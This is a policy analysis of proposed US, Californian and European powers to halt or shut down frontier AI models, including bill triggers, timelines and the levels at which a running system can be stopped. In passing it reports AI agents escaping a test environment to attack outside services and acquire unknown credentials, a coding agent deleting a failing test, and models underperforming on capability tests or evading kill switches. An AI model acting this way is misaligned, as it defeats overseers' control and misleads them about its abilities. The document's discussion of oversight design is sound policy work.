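The $14 billion figure would be right for a two-week halt of a model worth $7 billion a week to its developer and customers combined. An actual estimate would have to add up the developer's lost profits, the work customers could not do and any accidents the interruption caused, then subtract whatever people could do with a substitute.

Published figures deal with much larger interventions. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, an investor's model, predicts in its middle case that a pause in AI development would immediately lower the S&P 500 by about 28% and shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by about 34%. The predicted fall in the index ranged from about 22% to 32% when the investor changed the assumptions about how central AI is to economic growth, or how much its value depends on training new models.

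These figures don't measure the cost of temporarily halting one model. They reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years, and customers could switch to other models during a halt. Analysts who include falling share prices in *C* should also include them in *L*, because a catastrophe would make markets fall too.

A sudden shutdown would do the most harm to businesses that depend on a single model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said it could disrupt their work overnight, and that a switch triggered "too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said in the same article that smaller companies were more likely to depend on the same few models, because large ones can afford to invest in more of them.

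The cost of a halt will therefore probably rise as more work depends on AI, and so will the probability needed to justify one. Governments can slow that rise by preparing substitutes. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials writing the rules to consider whether developers must be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If a tested backup reduced the cost of the full halt from $14 billion to $3 billion, the threshold for a $100 billion loss would fall from 28% to 6%. The 8% alarm would then justify a full halt if no cheaper partial measure were available.

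### The triggers in the two House bills

Of the two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would let officials act on a risk of catastrophe, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require them to first determine that an incident "has occurred".

| Element | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
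| Harm to people | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | At least 10 killed |
| Economic harm | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | At least $100 million of economic damage |
| Events without physical or economic harm | Enough if they create the required risk | Interference with shutdown, concealment or loss of control |
| Events during tests | No general exemption | Exempt if they occur in red-teaming or other structured testing |

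The FRONTIER Act's definition has several parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to harm on the required scale, through a single incident. The incident must also take one of the routes that the bill lists:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
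- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is less strict about timing than the phrase suggests. It covers a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of harm. Read literally, the definition includes a risk that exists today even if the harm would come years later. A court might still read "imminent" as requiring that the harm be close, but lawmakers could settle the point by requiring imminent harm instead of a present risk.

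The bill also sets no minimum probability. "Material" presumably excludes remote possibilities, but an official can't determine from the word whether 3% is enough. This vagueness has one advantage, since a fixed percentage would be too high for a trillion-dollar disaster or too low for a much smaller one. Officials may also consider an order's drawbacks, but the bill does not require it. They could limit those drawbacks by restricting only certain users, purposes or means of access.

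The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold of harm but leaves officials less room to act before harm occurs. If they had convincing evidence that a model was helping terrorists make a biological weapon, they might have to wait for ten deaths before ordering a shutdown, unless the model had also concealed something or escaped control. The bill does tell officials to consider making developers prepare graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A developer could then act early, but the government itself could still give orders only after an incident.

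Its loss-of-control clause, on the other hand, is very broad. It covers any case outside testing in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A programming agent that deleted a failing test to make its code appear to work might meet that definition. Officials would have to keep their response proportionate, so they could not reasonably shut down a major model over one deleted test. But because the definition covers both dangerous incidents and everyday malfunctions, officials would have to separate them case by case.

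California's recommendations combine elements of both bills and add a condition. CalMatters reports that the state's shutdown power would apply when companies refused to contain a system themselves. This condition makes sense under the halting rule, because an order averts only the harm that the company would not have prevented anyway. But it could waste time if officials had to wait for a refusal while the company was still deciding what to do.

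UA.News reports that the proposal requires "compelling evidence". A judge could take this to mean that a catastrophe must be more likely than not, which would set the required probability at 50% however large the loss. For the full halt in the example, that threshold is right only when about $56 billion is at stake. For a $1 trillion loss, it would be about 18 times too high. The proposal would avoid this problem if the state needed compelling evidence only that a serious threat existed.

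### Would the July break-in have qualified?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for both bills, partly because it began in a test. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover a model's development and internal use, so the setting would not have mattered much. The agents appear to have taken two of the listed routes by carrying out a cyberattack and evading OpenAI's control. It is more doubtful that the scale was large enough, because the known damage from the break-in was nowhere near a billion dollars. Officials would have needed evidence that the agents could foreseeably have gone on to cause that much. They might have argued that agents able to break into one major platform could break into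 others. But OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until after the attack had ended, and by then officials would also have had to show that the danger remained.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, loss of control is enough to trigger an emergency measure, even without harm on that scale. The obstacle to using the Act in this case is its exemption for tests. The bill defines red-teaming, a search for weaknesses by simulated attack, as testing in a "controlled environment". Officials could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill also exempts but does not define.

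Broadband Breakfast also objects that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. The bill is ambiguous about unreleased models. It applies only to companies that offer covered technology to others, but it defines that technology solely by the cost of the computing power used to develop it. Officials might therefore be able to apply the law to an internal model at a company that sells other powerful models.

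The red-teaming exemption would fit Anthropic's incidents less well than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models had internet access because a vendor had mistakenly left it open, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic's test environment was arguably never controlled, although the company could also have relied on the words "structured testing".

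An exemption for tests is useful because it lets developers look for dangerous behaviour without risking a shutdown each time they find it. There is no good reason to extend it to attacks on outsiders. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a system gains unauthorised access to anything outside the test.

### Developers' own promises to stop

Developers can set triggers without waiting for a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a rare numerical trigger based on a forecast. The company promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and suggested a "better-than-even chance" of success within two years as a typical condition.

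Anthropic made one of the clearest capability-based promises in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, when it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

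The halting rule helps explain these exceptions. If a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, a company averts less harm by pausing its own work, so *e* falls. The company may also lose customers to that competitor, which raises its private cost. But the exceptions remove the promise when competitive pressure is strongest, and outsiders may be unable to check whether a company has a significant lead.

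This reasoning applies to pauses in development but is much weaker for emergencies. If one company's agents are attacking a hospital network, stopping them prevents harm whatever its competitors do. A developer could therefore drop its promise to pause research and still promise unconditionally to stop a running system that has escaped control.

Some companies are building the means to do this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defences that can detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. But a company could still change its own thresholds once reaching them became expensive. A developer also bears the lost revenue from halting but may bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to require a higher probability of catastrophe than society would before it stops.

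### How a known threshold changes behaviour

Stock exchanges have long used automatic emergency halts, known as circuit breakers. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in a day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted trading on four days, but the index did not reach the 13% level on any of them.

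China's experience was very different. On 1 January 2016 its regulators introduced a 15-minute halt if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and a halt for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. Falling prices set off both halts on 4 January, the first day of trading. On 7 January the market fell by 5% within about 15 minutes of opening, and by 7% almost as soon as trading resumed, which ended the trading day less than half an hour after it began. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

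Economists call the likely cause a magnet effect. As prices approach a threshold, investors who fear being unable to sell later try to sell immediately, which pushes prices towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) built a model in which the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit. China's two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so the first halt gave investors a strong reason to sell before the second. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rules were not the only cause of the panic.

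People might also rush to act if they expected an AI halt. Criminals could speed up an attack before they lost access to a model, and customers could start large jobs early, adding to the load on a system that officials wanted to slow down. A developer that expected an order might even publish its model's weights, after which nobody could enforce a halt. Officials would therefore have good reason to impose the first restriction without notice and tell the public immediately afterwards.

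Capability thresholds create a slower version of the problem. A developer that knows which score will trigger restrictions can stop testing just below it, or train a model to do badly on that test. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. In a stock market, by contrast, everyone can see the price and no single company controls the measurement. Attackers could also exploit a fixed AI trigger by faking signs of an emergency so that officials shut down a model their victims use for defence.

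Keeping every threshold secret would reduce this kind of gaming, but developers would not know what to avoid, and courts would struggle to tell a genuine emergency from an excuse. It would be better to publish the kinds of evidence that count, keep some of the tests private, and let officials act on several signs together. The steps should also be far enough apart that the first restriction gives people time to investigate before deciding on the next.

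## Who may order a shutdown, and under what limits

American officials have already stopped two leading AI models without a law written for the purpose. A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw them. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a critical commentator's account, describes the order as a one-page letter from the Secretary of Commerce to Anthropic's chief executive. The letter required an individual export licence before any foreign national, even one of Anthropic's own engineers, could use the models. By the same account, there had been no hearing, and no published rule had specified beforehand what would lead to such a letter.

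*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A shutdown law could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown and what it would shut off. The two bills before the House of Representatives do answer both questions, but differently.

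### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to order a shutdown. Section 8 creates a provisional order that the Secretary can issue quickly and a final order that needs more evidence.

To issue a provisional order, the Secretary must make a preliminary determination that a developer's training, release or internal use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, but can act against that official's advice. The Secretary does not need a technical assessment at this stage.

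The Secretary must then notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary can skip these steps by explaining why in writing, but must then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

The order takes effect as soon as officials serve it. It must describe the restrictions, the reasons for them, the deadline for compliance, the conditions for lifting them, and any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger. Unless it specifies otherwise, the order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

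The longest timetable for a developer that asks for a hearing looks like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials serve the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
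| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the timetable by applying early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the case. If the developer applied on the first day and the Secretary decided on day 20, the order would end by day 27 unless a final order replaced it.

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and carries the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence. It also lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so one department would both bring the case and decide it.

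A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

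The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the developer has met its conditions or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can apply for this at any time and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to pay that penalty for a while. Managers would find it harder to treat the criminal penalty as a business cost, since a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, and the court must grant one if it finds a violation.

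### Judges and the President

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an emergency order. It would have to set a schedule within ten days after a lawsuit was filed, and it could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

The court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer would never get ordinary judicial review. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days without publishing the order or defending it in court.

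Two other provisions limit the damage. Congress would receive the order within three days, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Still, 45 days is a long time for a company to go without its main product. When an American federal judge issues a restraining order without notifying the other side, it normally expires within 14 days, and the judge needs good cause to extend it. Congress could let a judge review provisional orders on a similar timetable without delaying the first halt.

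Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ignore any other such order and sue to block it. This is one of the bill's best features, but officials could get around it by giving another reason. For example, they could still use export controls if they cited foreign access to the technology.

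The exclusivity clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. The clause recognises another law's powers only if that law expressly mentions section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, does not. If Congress wanted to pass both bills, it could fix this with a one-line cross-reference, but it would still have to decide which Secretary's order prevailed when the two disagreed.

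### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a slowdown or shutdown, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps defend computer networks. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

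The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, measured at American cloud prices. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anadolu Agency reports that personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

The bill, unlike section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, requires companies to prepare for an order. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop new requests, cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut down the whole system. Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules.

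An order would have to match the severity and urgency of the incident, so officials might first restrict access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, since the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell affected users where possible, and confirm what it had done. Officials could check its compliance through audits, operating data and site visits.

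A company would have 48 hours to appeal to the Secretary, who would have five days to decide. The order would remain in force during the appeal. Failing to maintain a shutdown capability could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

The appeal is much faster than the FRONTIER Act's hearing, but the bill sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. Once the danger had passed, a company could argue that the order was no longer proportionate, but it would have to persuade the official who issued it or, presumably, a court. An expiry date would instead require the government to justify every extension.

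| Element | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Main coverage test | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Computing cost above $100 million, and $500 million in revenue |
| What an order can stop | Training, release and internal use | Running systems and access to them |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No stated limit |
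| Developer's first challenge | Decision within 30 days of a request | Decision within five days of an appeal |
| Fine for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to $20 million a day |

### What the bills cannot reach

Neither bill would do much about a model whose weights are already public. The FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not cover a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and ran them independently. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to control access to its own service, but the company cannot control copies on other people's machines. Neither bill would do much about stolen weights either, because a thief would ignore the law.

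Foreign developers are another gap. Congress can regulate a foreign company that does business in the United States, but officials would struggle to enforce an order if the company's staff and data centres were abroad.

The AI Kill Switch Act also gives Homeland Security no power to halt training, even if a company's tests show that a half-trained model is already dangerous. The revenue test excludes a laboratory that builds a powerful model but sells nothing. If read literally, it might even exempt a newly released model until it had a year of sales, unless regulators counted revenue from the company's older models. A company could still stop voluntarily in these cases, but the bill is meant to avoid relying on that.

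The FRONTIER Act covers more stages of a model's life, but section 8 doesn't require developers to build a working way to shut a model down. The Secretary might issue a lawful order that nobody at the company knows how to carry out. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the Secretary could not base an order on a federal agency's lawful use of a model, even if that use were dangerous.

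A combined law could take the duty to prepare from the AI Kill Switch Act and the time limits and control over training from the FRONTIER Act. Publicly available model weights and foreign laboratories would still need other measures, such as stronger security to prevent theft or agreements between governments.

### California and Europe

California's Senate Bill 1047, the vetoed bill discussed in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), would have required developers to have a means of shutdown ready before they began training a covered model. This duty would not have applied to copies outside the developer's control. The developer, not a state official, would have decided when to order a shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have gone to court. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, whether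 or not anyone used them in dangerous settings.

The study that Newsom commissioned by executive order in September 2026 appeared in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. In it, the Government Operations Agency recommended giving state officials the power that SB 1047 had left out. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so for the recommendation to become law, the legislature would have to pass a bill and his successor would have to sign it.

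The European Union already has a related power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

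The Commission's power is closer to a product recall than to an emergency order. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, the article sets no timetable for an emergency, and a withdrawal does not expire automatically. The power covers only a model's availability in Europe, so it could not stop an American company from training the same model or using it internally in the United States. But the EU's fine grows with a company's turnover. For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the AI Kill Switch Act's highest daily fine.

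Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would let a minister give directions to regulated infrastructure operators, including those running large data centres, when a threat to their computer systems endangered national security. A minister could perhaps use this power to isolate a data centre that an AI system was attacking. The power would fit less well if the systems were secure and the danger came from a model that the operator was running normally.

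### Emergency orders on the power grid

The long history of emergency electricity orders in the United States is a good guide to how time limits work in practice. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run during an emergency. If an order conflicts with environmental rules, it lasts no more than 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 90-day limits for its final orders and their renewals.

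For years the Energy Department used this power mainly for short crises. During the winter storm of February 2021, it allowed Texas power plants to exceed pollution limits for less than a week. But in May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before the plant was due to close under a plan its owner had made years earlier. The department issued another order when the 90 days ran out in August, and a third in November. Consumers Energy, the owner, reported a net cost of $29 million for about the first five weeks.

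The department said that the region risked running short of electricity, while Michigan's attorney general disputed that there was an emergency and challenged the orders. Either way, the 90-day limit did not end the intervention. Each renewal needed fresh reasons, but the official who wanted to continue also judged whether those reasons were good enough. The FRONTIER Act's renewals have the same weakness, although a court could review each one.

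Congress set tighter limits on emergency orders that respond to attacks on the grid. Under section 215A of the same law, an order expires after 15 days, and the Secretary can extend it for another 15 only if the President confirms in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary. Fifteen days may be too short to repair a dangerous AI model, but the procedure requires two people to agree and to review the facts far more often.

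The comparison has limits. An order to keep a power plant open usually costs its customers money, whereas an order to suspend a model stops a company from selling its product. Grid law lets plant owners recover the costs of an emergency order, but Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act offers developers no compensation, even if the danger turns out not to have existed. Compensating developers for mistaken orders would be fairer, and having to pay might make officials think harder before acting, though some might then hesitate in a real emergency.

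### Powers that never lapse

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how weak an expiry date can be. A national emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, but renewal takes little more than a notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the President can veto it, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers.

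An AI shutdown law could reverse this default. Officials could act alone for the first few weeks, but an order would end after a fixed total period, such as six months, unless Congress voted to extend it. By then the government would have had time to seek an ordinary court judgment or ask Congress for a new law. If it had persuaded neither a court nor Congress, its claim of an emergency would be weak.

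If an order expires after six months unless Congress renews it, a deadlocked Congress could let it lapse while the model is still dangerous. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting a court extend the order on clear evidence. The FRONTIER Act's duty to lift an order as soon as the risk has gone also helps, because the developer doesn't have to wait for the order to expire.

### Could a government use the power against its critics?

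A shutdown power would give officials leverage over some of the country's most valuable companies, even if they never used it. The Defense Department has already threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who says the government reserves this label for companies, such as Huawei, that are controlled by foreign adversaries. The critic read the threat as a warning to every American company to accept the government's terms or lose its business.

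An official who controlled a shutdown power could make a similar threat in private. A company that feared a 45-day suspension might change a product or drop a lawsuit before the official issued any order. Without an order, none of the bill's hearings or reports to Congress would apply. This is the hardest kind of abuse to prevent by procedure, but a law could at least require officials to record every warning that they might use the power, and protect employees who reported improper threats.

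Abuse through an actual order is easier to control. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, disclosure of evidence and notice to Congress, which would make a false claim of danger harder to sustain. Its weakest point is the choice of hearing officer, and Congress could give that choice to someone outside the Commerce Department. Congress could also require the Under Secretary to agree to an order, not just be consulted, though this would add little protection if the President could dismiss both officials.

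A government without a shutdown law can still abuse its power, as critics of the June order and the threat to Anthropic would point out. A narrow law with an exclusivity clause could give companies more protection than they have now. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, has no such clause, so it would add to the powers officials already have.

### Speed and due process

An AI system can do a great deal of damage before a hearing is over. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI's models operated on the internet unchecked for four days in July and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. If a shutdown order had required a week's notice, the episode would have ended before the order could be issued.

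American constitutional law does not always require a hearing before a shutdown. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a coal mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. It did so because the danger was urgent and the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the owner could then go to court.

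The FRONTIER Act also lets officials act first and hear the company later, but it has no equivalent of the five-day decision, and its bar on early court review is stricter. A court might still uphold it because the potential harm is larger. If Congress combined the AI Kill Switch Act's five-day deadline for a decision with quick access to a judge, officials could still stop a model at once, and a company would wait about a week for a first independent opinion instead of up to 45 days.

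Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to push companies to close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That power would reduce the number of emergencies, but it belongs in ordinary regulation, where there is time for a full hearing. If lawmakers added it to section 8, officials might use emergency procedures for problems that were not emergencies.

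### Do officials know enough?

Officials would have to judge technical evidence quickly, and much of it would come from the company they might shut down. To provide a second source, the FRONTIER Act would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verifier with access to their unredacted records. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

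This is a sensible answer for the largest companies, but it leaves the Secretary without a verifier's opinion on smaller companies that train frontier models. Seventy-two hours is also a long time if agents are already attacking other systems. And because the developer would choose and pay its verifier, the verifier might hesitate to refer a client's model for shutdown. The bill partly addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence.

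Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA would bring experience with cyberattacks but would probably need outside help with a biological threat. Neither bill requires a technical body to agree to the final decision, since experts may disagree and someone accountable has to decide. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act without an assessment for the first few days but require one before the order could continue.

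Some critics think a compulsory switch would be dangerous whoever controlled it. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that such a switch would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, was an encryption device designed so that government agencies would hold keys to unlock users' messages. The plan collapsed after companies and security researchers rejected it. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch itself would probably cause a disaster.

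The Clipper comparison is only partly fair, because the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company and gives the government no key. But an attacker who broke into those controls could turn off a service that hospitals or power companies rely on. A law that requires a shutdown capability should also require companies to protect it at least as carefully as the model's weights.

### State and federal orders

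The FRONTIER Act would leave room for a separate California shutdown power, perhaps by accident. Its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and its limits on state law cover transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but not emergency orders. A federal court could still strike down a state order that conflicted with a federal decision.

Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, proposed on 19 November to change the bill so that it would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protected people more than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text of the revised bill had not appeared by 29 November. Even with that text, judges would have to decide whether a state shutdown order was "more protective", which would be hard if the order also cut off people who used the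 model for defence.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the argument of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. If California adopted a shutdown power, the state would probably be sued over it.

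There is some agreement that catastrophes are a federal matter. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad federal limits on state laws, said at a debate in Washington on 1 December that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The case for federal authority is strong for emergency orders, because a model runs for users in every state at once. If California told a company to stop a model and the federal government told it to keep the model running for national defence, the company could not obey both.

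But if only federal officials could order a shutdown, no one else could step in when they failed to act. California is home to several of the largest developers, and its officials might learn of a danger first. A state could have the right to ask the Secretary for an order and receive a written answer within a day or two. If no answer came, the state could issue a short-term order itself. That would provide a second chance to stop a disaster without letting fifty states run separate shutdown systems.

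### Prospects in December 2026

Neither House bill has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

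Other proposals would give officials less direct power. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work out how to detect and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its guidelines would help organisations track and monitor their agents, which would be useful before an emergency order but could not replace one.

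The next Congress looks more favourable. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, so he doesn't seem to think a kill switch is enough.

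President Trump is the largest obstacle to the FRONTIER Act. On 14 September he dismissed AI company leaders' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. He was not speaking specifically about shutdown powers, and three months earlier his own Commerce Department had used export controls with the same effect as a shutdown. He might accept a law that confirmed his officials' power to stop a model, but the FRONTIER Act would also limit his own powers.

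The Democrats could not pass a law over his objection on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Both shutdown bills have Republican sponsors, which makes 60 Senate votes plausible.

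## How a running AI system can be shut down

An official who orders a shutdown will rarely be able to carry it out personally. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list what the official would first have to find out: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The answers differ greatly between a chatbot account and a program running on a stranger's computer.

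### Six levels of intervention

Companies can interrupt an AI system at any level from the customer's account down to the electricity supply. The 35-second figure in this table comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, a company post about its research systems. The other speeds are rough estimates that assume whoever can shut the system down is willing to do so.

| Level | Who holds the switch | Likely speed | What else stops | What survives |
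|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and interfaces | Developer or reseller | Seconds to minutes | Other people's work on the same account | The model, and answers it has already given |
| Agent software and credentials | Company running the agent, owners of the systems it uses | Seconds, for known credentials | Other programs using the same credentials | Unknown credentials, programs running elsewhere |
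| Model servers | Developer or hosting company | Up to 35 seconds at OpenAI | Other jobs using the stopped copies | Copies on other servers |
| Cloud and network | Cloud and network companies | Minutes to days | Other services on the same connections | The disconnected model, any missed connection |
| Chips | Data centre operator | Minutes | Other work on the same chips | The saved weights |
| Electric power | Data centre operator, utility | Hours to days | Everything in the building | Machines on backup power, the saved weights |

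At the top level, a developer can close an account, cancel an access key, block an internet address or turn off one capability for everyone. These measures can be very precise, but only if the developer can tell its customers apart, which Anthropic could not do in June.

The next level is the software that carries out an agent's instructions, often called a harness. Its operator can stop the program or cancel the passwords and keys it uses. Axios reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, makes a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the company claims that the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, the product can only block credentials the operator knows about, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired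 and used accounts and access tokens unknown to their operators.

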